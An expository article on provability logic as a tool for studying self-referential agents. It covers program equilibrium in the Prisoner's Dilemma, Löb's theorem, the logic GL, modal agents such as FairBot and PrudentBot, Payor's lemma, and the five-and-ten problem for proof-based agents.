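# Decidable toy logics as laboratories for studying self-referential agents

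## What is a self-referential agent, and why study one in a small logic?

A self-referential agent is a decision-maker whose choice depends partly on facts about its own reasoning. The self-reference can be direct, as when a program must judge whether its own conclusions are reliable before acting on them. It can also be indirect, as when two agents each try to predict the other. Logicians, game theorists and computer scientists study such agents in very small formal systems. The main ones are provability logic, which describes what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs, and games between short computer programs. These systems leave out nearly everything about real agents, but they allow researchers to work out exactly what an agent will do.

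Suppose two programs can read each other's source code, and each should cooperate only if the other does. If both use the obvious design, which is to run the other program and copy its answer, neither ever returns an answer. Program A starts by running program B on A's code, B starts by running A on B's code, that copy of A runs B again, and so on. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) identifies this infinite regress as the reason plain simulation fails.

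The rule "cooperate exactly when the other does" has a second problem. Even if both programs could finish, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy it, so something else would have to determine the outcome.

### Games between programs

These questions are usually studied in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the table, Row's payoff comes first.

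| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Whatever Column does, Row gets one point more by defecting, and the same holds for Column. So in the standard analysis both players defect and get 1 each, though they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) takes up an old argument against this verdict. Suppose that both players are perfectly rational and know everything about the situation, including each other's rationality. Then Column, being in the same position as Row, will reason the same way and reach the same answer. Row is therefore choosing between 2 and 1, and should cooperate. The weak point is the step from "we are alike" to "my choice settles yours". If the players choose separately, Row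 would still do better to defect, whatever the shared reasoning concludes. Douglas Hofstadter called this style of reasoning "superrationality", and decision theorists still dispute it.

Programs can replace the assumed likeness with something a player can check. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program reads the other's text and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the table above gives the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with introducing the idea and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Preston McAfee had independently described the key program in 1984.

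That program is now called CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz (2004) proves in *Program Equilibrium* that two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. Because their texts match, both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a program with different text, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the deviating player gets at most 1. The old argument for defection fails because it depends on the other player's action staying fixed, and here changing one's program changes that action too. CliqueBot also avoids a regress because it never runs its opponent and only compares two files, which always takes a finite time. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

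CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and they cooperate back.

Equilibrium alone guarantees little, though. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since nobody can do better than 1 against an unconditional defector. By Tennenholtz's general theorem, a set of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it by some choice of actions, possibly random, and everyone gets at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the most that player can secure when everyone else acts to hold them down, which is 1 in the table. Some of the payoffs this allows are lopsided. For example, suppose both players submit a program whose instructions are "if the texts match, cooperate as player 1, but as player 2 toss a coin; if they differ,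 defect". Player 1 then averages 1 point and player 2 averages 2.5, and neither gains by switching programs.

A more practical problem with CliqueBot is that it compares the text of programs rather than their behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, calls it "a poor citizen" because it rejects an agent that behaves identically but has different formatting. Barasz and colleagues expect that a population of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". One repair is to accept more programs. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, defined a program that recognises a whole class of "kin" as well as its exact copies. Another repair is to supply a list of approved texts, but then the programmer has done the interesting reasoning in advance and the program just looks up the result. To judge an unfamiliar program, an agent would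 have to work out what that program does, and one way to do that is to prove a theorem about it. The other program may itself be searching for proofs about the agent, so the agent needs a language that can state facts about proofs, including its own.

### Sentences about proofs, and sentences about themselves

The standard choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the usual formal theory of the natural numbers. PA directly concerns only addition, multiplication and the like, but Kurt Gödel's coding technique lets it also express facts about formulas and proofs. The technique assigns a number to every symbol, then combines these to give every formula, and every finite list of formulas, its own number. A proof is such a list, in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Checking a proof is mechanical, so an arithmetical formula can express the relation "the number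 *p* codes a correct proof of the formula with number *x*". Putting "there is a *p* such that" in front gives a formula that holds of *x* exactly when *x* codes a provable sentence.

Logicians write □A for the arithmetical sentence "there is a PA proof of A". This is easy to confuse with PA ⊢ A, the statement that PA proves A. Levine stresses that PA ⊢ A is a statement people make about PA from outside, whereas □A is a sentence of arithmetic and can itself appear as a line in a PA proof. Most of what follows depends on this distinction.

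Computations have codes too, so "program X cooperates with program Y" is an arithmetical sentence, which PA may or may not prove.

CliqueBot's text has to refer to itself, but it can't include a full copy of itself, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on without end. Programmers get round this with a quine, a program that reconstructs its own text. A quine has two parts. The first part stores the text of the second as data. The second part writes out the line of code that stores the data, then writes out the data itself. The output is the complete text of the program, which the program can then compare with any other text.

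The equivalent for sentences is the diagonal lemma. For every arithmetical property C(x) there is a sentence B such that

PA ⊢ B ↔ C(⌜B⌝),

where ⌜B⌝ is the code number of B. In effect B is the sentence "my own code number has property C". To build it, consider the operation that takes the code of a formula F(x) and returns the code of the sentence F(⌜F⌝), the formula applied to its own code. This is a computable operation on numbers, so arithmetic can define it; call it *d*. Now let F(x) be the formula C(*d*(x)), and let B be F(⌜F⌝). Unpacking the definition, B is C(*d*(⌜F⌝)), and *d*(⌜F⌝) is the code of F(⌜F⌝), which is B. The sentence never contains a copy of itself, only a recipe for computing its own number.

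### Löb's theorem

Gödel used the lemma to build a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and showed that PA cannot prove it if PA is consistent. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that PA proves equivalent to its own provability (H ↔ □H). H is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and both possibilities look coherent. The same ambiguity arises when two programs each cooperate exactly when the other does, since they could both cooperate or both defect.

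Martin Löb settled the question three years later by proving what is now called Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. In symbols, if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P. Henkin's sentence meets this condition by construction, so PA proves it, and it is true.

The result is strange on first meeting. One would expect PA to prove □P → P for every P, since whatever PA proves about numbers is in fact true. But it manages this only in the cases where it already proves P outright. The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* entry sets it out, needs the diagonal lemma and three facts about the box, which logicians now call the Löb conditions:

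1. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. (A proof is something that PA can check.)
2. PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). (One can chain proofs together.)
3. PA ⊢ □A → □□A. (PA can carry out the reasoning behind condition 1 itself.)

Assume that PA ⊢ □P → P. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S, roughly "if I am provable, then P", for which PA ⊢ S ↔ (□S → P). Then:

- From S → (□S → P), conditions 1 and 2 give PA ⊢ □S → (□□S → □P).
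- Condition 3 gives PA ⊢ □S → □□S. Combining the two, PA ⊢ □S → □P.
- By the assumption, □P implies P. Hence PA ⊢ □S → P.
- But □S → P is exactly what S is equivalent to, so PA ⊢ S. By condition 1, PA ⊢ □S.
- The last two results together give PA ⊢ P.

The assumption comes in only once, at the third step. Everything before it holds for any P whatever.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be a contradiction, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that PA does not prove a contradiction and is therefore consistent. If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

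This affects even simple agents. DefectBot is a program that ignores its input and defects, and PA easily proves that it defects. But as Barasz and colleagues note, PA cannot prove "there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that even one sentence is unprovable in PA would prove that PA is consistent. The slightly stronger theory PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove the statement. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore know that its opponent defects and still be unable to rule out a PA proof that it cooperates.

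### The logic GL

None of the steps in Löb's proof mentioned a particular number, or any detail of the coding. They used the box, the connectives "if", "and" and "not", and a handful of rules. Provability logic keeps just those. Its standard system is GL, for Gödel and Löb. The formulas of GL consist of letters (p, q and so on) that stand for arbitrary sentences, the contradiction ⊥, the ordinary connectives, and □. There are no numerals and no quantifiers such as "for every x". The axioms are:

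- every tautology of ordinary propositional logic;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem turned into a formula.

GL has two rules: from A and A → B, infer B; and from a theorem A, infer □A. The third Löb condition, □A → □□A, needs no axiom because it follows from the rest. □A → A is not an axiom either, although the corresponding principle, that what one knows is true, is central to many logics of knowledge. If GL included it for every A, the second rule and Löb's axiom would yield a contradiction. The Löb axiom first appeared in this modal form in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics.

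A realisation of a modal formula replaces each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and each □ with PA's own provability formula. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL, despite its simplicity, is complete in the following sense: GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every realisation of it. It is fairly easy to show that PA proves every realisation of a theorem of GL, since the axioms of GL are just facts about PA. The converse is harder to prove. It guarantees that GL includes every general principle about provability that PA can prove and that can be written with boxes and connectives alone. The theorem also shows what PA cannot prove. Since GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, there is a sentence of arithmetic for which PA fails to prove "either this or its negation is provable". It follows that PA proves neither that sentence nor its negation.

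Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, report a complete proof of Solovay's theorem in Lean 4, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They finished the proof in April 2025 and know of no earlier mechanisation of the arithmetical side of provability logic. They also mechanised a companion theorem of Solovay's, which covers what is true rather than what PA can prove. For example, ¬□⊥ is true, but neither PA nor GL proves it. Adding all instances of □A → A to GL and dropping the rule that infers □A from A gives the formulas that are true under every realisation. Any question about this larger logic reduces to a question about GL.

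GL is also decidable, unlike PA. A logic is decidable if a single algorithm, given any formula, always halts with the right answer to whether the formula is a theorem. An algorithm can list all PA proofs and wait for a given sentence to turn up, but it will run forever if the sentence has no proof, and by a theorem of Alonzo Church no other algorithm can decide every sentence. In GL, every formula that is not a theorem has a finite counterexample, which is a small branching diagram. The formula limits the size of this diagram, so an algorithm can check all the candidates and stop. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required grows only moderately with the length of the formula, but the known algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case.

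### A laboratory for agents

Together these results provide something like a laboratory. If a GL formula about what an agent can prove about its opponent determines the agent's action, then what two such agents do when they meet is a question about GL, and a computer can answer it. The simplest interesting example of such an agent is FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Two people who worked on *Robust Cooperation* wrote a program that answers these questions. According to *A primer on provability logic*, a guide for researchers who work on such agents, the program ran fast enough to verify the paper's examples, whatever its worst-case running time.

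Few other ways of modelling an agent offer this. With arbitrary formulas of arithmetic, one can easily define an agent whose action cannot be settled by a proof in PA, PA+1 or any further theory reached by adding consistency axioms one at a time. With actual programs, Barasz and colleagues write, proofs about algorithms that call each other are "difficult and untidy", because they depend delicately on limits to proof length. The researchers therefore prove their theorems about idealised agents and then apply them to programs, which they call a "bait-and-switch". They defend this on the grounds that versions of Löb's theorem exist for proofs of limited length, and that the same theorems hold with suitable limits.

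That defence covers only one of the idealisations. These agents can search through every proof, while a real program has to stop at some point. They also read their opponent's complete source code, though agents ordinarily have only partial information about one another. FairBot is unexploitable only on the assumption that PA proves nothing false about what programs do. Finally, a proof search either finds a proof or gives no answer. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence about it long before finding a proof, and GL cannot express degrees of confidence.

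## How can one compute what two proof-seeking programs will do?

FairBot's whole design fits on one line of provability logic. Write [X(Y)] for the arithmetical sentence "X cooperates when its opponent is Y". FairBot is then the agent for which PA proves, whatever the opponent X,

[FairBot(X)] ↔ □[X(FairBot)].

FairBot appears on both sides of the line, which the diagonal lemma allows. Barasz and colleagues trace the design to a 2010 post by cousin_it on the forum LessWrong, and they credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself.

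As defined, FairBot cannot be run, because its search never ends if there is no proof to find. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an encyclopedia article about contests between such agents, avoids this problem by giving each agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. The agent can use the oracle to learn immediately whether PA proves a given sentence. The results below are about agents with this oracle.

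### Modal agents and their ranks

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with everyone, since PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake, and that it looks decent only because people picture CooperateBot as a person. They give the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, and nobody thinks the patient is obliged to cooperate in return.

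Their improved agent, PrudentBot, therefore applies a second test. It cooperates when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥, so "PA+1 proves A" amounts to "PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies A", and the rule becomes

[PrudentBot(X)] ↔ □[X(PrudentBot)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DefectBot)]).

The general definition follows the same pattern. An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank lower than k, and a GL formula φ such that PA proves, for every opponent Z,

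[X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]).

Every letter in φ must lie inside a box. A rank-0 agent can therefore use only what PA proves about how the opponent treats it. A rank-1 agent can also use what PA proves about how the opponent treats certain rank-0 agents, and so on for higher ranks. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot all have rank 0; the formulas for the last two are the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false). PrudentBot has rank 1 because its definition refers to DefectBot. Letting agents refer only to lower ranks rules out circular definitions, in which X's definition refers to Y and Y's refers to X.

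One more rank-0 agent will be useful. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", comes from Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, where it has a limit on the length of its proofs. Without the limit its rule is

[CupodBot(X)] ↔ ¬□¬[X(CupodBot)].

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot exchanges the two actions, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

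The definition of a modal agent excludes some programs. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves that two opponents act alike against everyone, every modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot cooperates with exact copies of itself but defects against reworded ones, so it is not a modal agent.

### Why every letter must sit inside a box

When two modal agents meet, their rules become a pair of equations. Each agent's action depends on what PA proves about the other's action, so the unknowns appear on both sides. The system may also contain equations for side matches, such as how PrudentBot's opponent treats DefectBot. Side matches always involve an agent of lower rank, so the list of equations is finite.

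Equations like this need not have exactly one solution. The rule "cooperate exactly when the other does", which has no box, allows two outcomes when both agents follow it. If the second agent instead does the opposite of the first, the equations are p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬p, which have no solution. Barasz and colleagues criticize earlier work by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge on these grounds, because it looked for consistent combinations like these and often found several or none.

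Requiring p to occur only inside boxes removes both problems. For any such formula φ(p), the fixed-point theorem for GL guarantees a formula ψ, without the letter p, for which GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). The uniqueness theorem adds that any two solutions are provably equivalent. *A primer on provability logic* extends both results to several equations at once, which is how a match is expressed, and notes that the proof is constructive, so a program can follow it to find the solution.

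A solution in GL must still be connected to what the agents do, because [X(Y)] is not a GL formula but a long sentence of arithmetic that comes from the agents' source code and the diagonal lemma. Barasz and colleagues make the connection with an arithmetical version of uniqueness: if two sentences of PA both provably satisfy the same boxed equation, PA proves them equivalent. [X(Y)] satisfies the equation by the definition of the agents, and the GL solution also satisfies it, so the two must agree. A match therefore has exactly one outcome, which depends only on the two agents' formulas (and those of the simpler agents they mention), not on the programming language, the variable names or the way the code obtains its own text.

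### Climbing the chain

One can find the outcome without ever writing the solution down. The method evaluates all the sentences in the match at heights 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a single rule for the box:

□P is true at a height exactly when P is true at every lower height.

The ordinary connectives work as usual at each height. At height 0 there are no lower heights, so every box is true, even □⊥. At height 1 a box's value depends on height 0, at height 2 on heights 0 and 1, and so on. The condition on letters ensures that every unknown lies inside a box, so its value at each height depends only on values at lower heights, and we can compute the values in order even though the equations are circular. The solution is also unique, because any two solutions agree at height 0, where every box is true, and if they agree at all heights below a given one, they agree at that height too.

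Gödel's sentence, which satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, is a good first exercise. At height 0, □p is true, so p is false. At height 1, □p is false because p failed at height 0, so p is true. The same failure makes □p false at every later height, so p stays true. The final value is therefore "true", and Gödel's sentence is indeed true if PA is consistent.

The persisting value is the right one, as the sentences □⊥, □□⊥ and so on help to show. The sentence with n boxes is true at the heights below n and false from n upwards. In reality all these sentences are false, since PA does not prove a contradiction, does not prove that it proves one, and so on. Every height therefore gives some of them the wrong value, but greater heights do so only for sentences with more boxes. Now suppose that a sentence A, with no free letters, holds at every height from n on. Then "if not □…□⊥ (n boxes), then A" holds at every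 height, which for a sentence without letters is enough to make it a theorem of GL, and hence of PA. Its "if" part is true and is what PA+n assumes, so A is true and PA+n proves it.

The height at which a match settles thus measures how strong a theory is needed to predict it. PA itself proves an action that is the same from height 0 on, and PA+2 is sufficient for one that settles at height 2. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter version of the same work on robust cooperation, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues remark that some PA+n settles every match between the agents they define.

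The procedure also needs a stopping rule. If □P is false at one height, it is false at every later height, because P still fails somewhere below. So each box can change only once, from true to false. □P is true at the next height exactly when both □P and P are true at the present one, so if no box changes between two successive heights, nothing changes after that. With m different boxed formulas in the equations, the match must settle by height m.

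Matches between agents are much easier to decide than GL formulas in general because the agents' formulas contain no free letters. Deciding an arbitrary GL formula is PSPACE-complete, as *A primer* states. The difficulty comes from free letters, whose values can vary from point to point in the branching diagrams that serve as counterexamples. Without letters, a formula's truth at a point depends only on the point's height, which is the length of the longest path leading down from it, so a single chain of heights can replace the branching diagrams. A letter-free formula with m boxed parts can therefore be decided in polynomial time by filling in a table for heights 0 to m and checking that the formula is true in every column. *A primer* raises the possibility that the agents' formulas are simply too short for the PSPACE result to matter in practice, but the absence of free letters is a firmer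 reason for optimism.

LaVictoire and colleagues wrote their program for computing match outcomes in Haskell. Berns's ModalAgents (2026) is a library that formalises the underlying theory, the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, in the proof assistant Lean 4, which checks proofs about those outcomes. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), the library keeps the original unbounded notion of provability, so it has no proof lengths, and it has no evaluator for running programs against each other.

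### Working the matches

The table gives the results for seven matches, with C for cooperate, D for defect and the first agent's action first.

| Match | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C |
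| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and CupodBot | C, D | D, C | D, C |

**FairBot against itself.** Let p and q mean that the first and second agents cooperate, so that p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. At height 0 both boxes are true, so both agents cooperate. At height 1 both boxes are true again because both agents cooperated at height 0. The same happens at every later height. The tie between mutual cooperation and mutual defection resolves to cooperation because every box is true at height 0 and FairBot cooperates when its box is true.

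CupodBot defects when its box is true. Against itself it defects at height 0, and a proof of defection is available at every height after that. Löb's theorem yields whichever action an agent has made conditional on a proof, which need not be cooperation.

Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. One could use PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, and the other PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These theories contradict each other, but each includes everything that PA proves. So if PA proves that both agents cooperate, both find the proof they need and cooperate. PA can verify this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that both agents cooperate, and therefore they do.

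**FairBot against DefectBot.** DefectBot never cooperates, so FairBot's rule becomes [FairBot(DefectBot)] ↔ □⊥. The formula □⊥ is true at height 0 and false at every greater height. So FairBot defects, as it should, but PA cannot prove this, because height 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything.

**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot always passes the first test. The second test requires a proof that, if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot never defects, so the formula inside the box becomes ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥, and PrudentBot's rule reduces to □□⊥. PrudentBot therefore cooperates at heights 0 and 1 and defects from height 2 on. It gets the 3 points that FairBot gives up, and an observer needs PA+2 to prove that it defects.

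**PrudentBot against FairBot.** As above, FairBot's action against DefectBot is □⊥. The second test therefore requires PA to prove "¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥", a tautology, so FairBot passes at every height. This leaves only the first test, so PrudentBot cooperates if it proves that FairBot does. FairBot likewise cooperates if it proves that PrudentBot does, so the match has the same equations as FairBot against itself.

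To compute what PrudentBot does against itself, we first need its action against DefectBot. In that match, its first test is □⊥ and its second is trivially true, so its action is again □⊥. PrudentBot therefore passes its own second test for the same reason FairBot does, which leaves p ↔ □p. Both copies cooperate at every height.

Suppose FairBot plays CupodBot. Let a mean that FairBot cooperates and c that CupodBot cooperates, so that a ↔ □c and c ↔ ¬□¬a. At height 0 every box is true. FairBot treats this as proof that CupodBot cooperates, so it cooperates, while CupodBot treats it as proof that FairBot defects, so it defects. At height 1, FairBot's box is false because CupodBot defected at height 0, so FairBot defects. CupodBot's box is also false because FairBot cooperated at height 0, so CupodBot cooperates. Both boxes stay false at every greater height, so FairBot ends with 3 points and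 CupodBot with 0.

CupodBot loses because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects. FairBot defects only because its search for a proof fails, and PA can never prove that a search for a PA proof fails. PA+1 can prove that FairBot's search fails. If CupodBot searched for proofs in PA+1 instead, its rule would be c ↔ ¬□(¬□⊥ → ¬a). The same calculation then shows that CupodBot defects at every height and FairBot defects from height 1, so a modest increase in logical strength replaces exploitation with mutual defection.

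### Why PrudentBot's second test uses PA+1

PrudentBot faces the same obstacle, and its designers met it by using a stronger theory for one of its two tests. Suppose that they had used PA for both. Call the resulting agent WeakPrudentBot:

[WeakPrudentBot(X)] ↔ □[X(WeakPrudentBot)] ∧ □¬[X(DefectBot)].

WeakPrudentBot still cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds. When it meets itself, its second test therefore requires PA to prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. On the chain, □¬□⊥ is true at height 0 and false at every greater height, so two WeakPrudentBots cooperate at height 0 and defect at every other height. They would cooperate if each could prove in PA that the other defects against DefectBot, but neither can.

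FairBot does no better against WeakPrudentBot. Both cooperate at height 0. At height 1, WeakPrudentBot defects because its second test has failed, while FairBot still cooperates because it checks only height 0. From height 2 onward, both defect.

Using PA+1 solves the problem by letting the agent assume PA's consistency when it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. The agent needs this assumption because the opponent defects when its proof search fails, and PA alone cannot prove that the search fails. The first test can stay in PA because a FairBot-like opponent cooperates when its search succeeds, and PA can prove that cooperation using Löb's theorem.

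Barasz and colleagues add that an even stronger theory, PA+n for some larger n, would let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it exploitable. A commenter on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* gives an example of an agent that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, or [X(Z)] ↔ □□[Z(X)]. Like FairBot, this agent cooperates with itself and is unexploitable if PA proves only truths. But its action against DefectBot is □□⊥, which does not become false until height 2. The agent passes PrudentBot's second test only if PA+1 proves ¬□□⊥, which is PA+1's own consistency. PA+1 cannot prove this, so PrudentBot defects, and the doubly boxed agent eventually defects too. A PrudentBot whose second test used PA+2 would cooperate with it.

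FairBot and this agent cooperate with each other, so FairBot gets 2 points where PrudentBot gets 1. This match is a counterexample to Arbital's claim that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot, if "dominates" means doing at least as well against every opponent. PrudentBot does better than FairBot against naive cooperators, but worse against some agents whose cooperation is harder to prove, because it defects against them.

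### Why a good agent has to ask about third parties

PrudentBot has to refer to some agent besides its opponent, although its reference to DefectBot looks like an ad hoc fix. Barasz and colleagues prove that a rank-0 agent, which looks only at how its opponent treats it, cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Specifically, if X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

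The proof is short. Let φ be X's formula.

1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA proves [X(CooperateBot)] ↔ φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with it. So PA proves [X(FairBot)] ↔ φ(□[X(FairBot)]).
3. By assumption PA proves [X(FairBot)]. It can check that proof, so it also proves □[X(FairBot)]. That sentence is therefore provably equivalent to ⊤.
4. GL allows one to replace a formula by a provable equivalent anywhere, even inside a box. Step 2 then gives [X(FairBot)] ↔ φ(⊤).
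5. By step 1, φ(⊤) is X's action against CooperateBot. Since PA proves [X(FairBot)], it proves [X(CooperateBot)] as well.

If X provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with X. In that case, X can distinguish FairBot from an agent that cooperates with everyone only by checking how each treats other agents.

The theorem holds for every case of mutual cooperation with FairBot, despite the word "provably." An agent such as CupodBot can cooperate with FairBot without PA being able to prove it, but FairBot defects against any such agent because it cooperates only when PA proves that the other agent will.

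The commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* maps out the simplest rank-0 agents completely, with some help from Anthropic's model Claude. If an agent's formula has no box inside another box, it can consult only three facts: whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates, whether PA proves that the opponent defects, and whether PA proves a contradiction. An unexploitable agent has to defect whenever the first of these is missing. That leaves four rules:

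- never cooperate;
- cooperate if PA is inconsistent;
- cooperate if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates;
- cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, which is FairBot.

Only FairBot cooperates with itself. The third rule might look like a more careful version of FairBot, but its extra caution makes it defect at height 0, where PA is inconsistent. Löbian cooperation depends on cooperating at height 0, so for the third rule there is no proof of cooperation at height 1 or any later height.

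### Payor's lemma and cooperation in groups

FairBot's cooperation with itself relies on Löb's theorem. A lemma due to James Payor reaches cooperation by a shorter route. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, states it as follows, where ⊢ means "it is provable that":

if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Critch takes x to be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x says that the group verifiably cooperates. The sentence □x → x says that the group will cooperate if someone can verify that it will, and Critch calls a group with this property trustworthy. The lemma's assumption is that the group cooperates if it is verifiably trustworthy, and its conclusion is that the group cooperates. The proof takes six lines:

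1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). This is a tautology: if x is true, then anything implies it.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). This follows from line 1 by the first two Löb conditions. A group that verifiably cooperates is verifiably trustworthy.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x). This follows from line 4 by the first Löb condition. The group is verifiably trustworthy.
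6. ⊢ x. This follows from lines 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

Line 4 is the condition Löb's theorem requires, so a reader who already knows the theorem could stop there. Payor's argument continues because it does not use the theorem.

A comment on Critch's earlier post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives another proof, by pictures, for the case where x is equivalent to □(□x → x). The comment works with general diagrams, but the proof is easy to follow on the chain of heights. Suppose that x fails at some height. Then □(□x → x) fails there, so at some lower height □x is true and x is false. Since x is false there, the same reasoning gives a still lower height where x is false, which contradicts □x. So x never fails.

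To apply the lemma, one needs a group that satisfies its assumption. It is enough for each member i, whose cooperation is the sentence xᵢ, to follow the rule

xᵢ ↔ □(□x → x),

where x is the conjunction of all the xᵢ. If the box on the right is true, every member cooperates, so x is true, and that is line 3. The members need no common source code, and the group can be any size. Nor does the rule make them easy victims. If one member always defects, then x is provably false, and □x → x says that PA does not prove a contradiction. PA can't prove that, so the other members defect too.

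In PA, the new rule adds no new behaviour to FairBot. Löb's axiom makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so each member cooperates exactly when it proves that everyone does. With two players, this is equivalent to FairBot. If p is the agent's own action and q is its opponent's, the rule becomes p ↔ □p ∧ □q. FairBot's rule, p = □q, satisfies this because whenever PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. By the uniqueness theorem, there is no other solution.

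The lemma's main advantage is that it requires less of the logic than Löb's theorem does. Payor's proof uses only the first two Löb conditions and constructs no auxiliary sentence, whereas Löb's theorem needs all three conditions and the diagonal lemma. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, meaning every logic whose box obeys those two conditions. Löb's theorem is false in some of these logics. The post is about agents that reason with probabilities about their own beliefs, and it reports that Löb's theorem is known to fail for them. If such agents can cooperate, a rule of Payor's kind is a more promising place to start than FairBot's.

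## What does the logic show about an agent that chooses by proving what its own actions lead to?

FairBot and PrudentBot follow rules, fixed in advance by their designers, for which proofs lead to which actions. An agent that had to cope with unfamiliar situations would need a more general method. A natural one is to look for a proof of "if I do *a*, I get *u*" for each available action, then take the action with the highest proven payoff. Such a proof-based agent needs no special instructions about opponents, predictors or copies of itself, since it can use anything that provably follows from its doing *a*. However, the simplest versions can fail when choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

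### Five dollars or ten

The agent wants money and may take either the 5 or the 10. PA easily proves "if I take the 10, I get 10". But "if" is weaker in PA than in ordinary speech, because "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. If the agent takes the 5, then "if I take the 10, I get nothing" and "if I take the 10, I get a million" are both true.

Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that taking the 10 yields nothing. If it finds one it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. This looks like a harmless precaution. But taking the 10 does yield 10, and PA can prove that, so "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is provably equivalent to "I do not take the 10". Write q for "I take the 5". The agent then satisfies

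q ↔ □q,

which is Henkin's sentence again. By Löb's theorem PA proves q, so the agent takes the 5. Two PrudentBots satisfy the same equation when they cooperate, and here it costs the agent five dollars.

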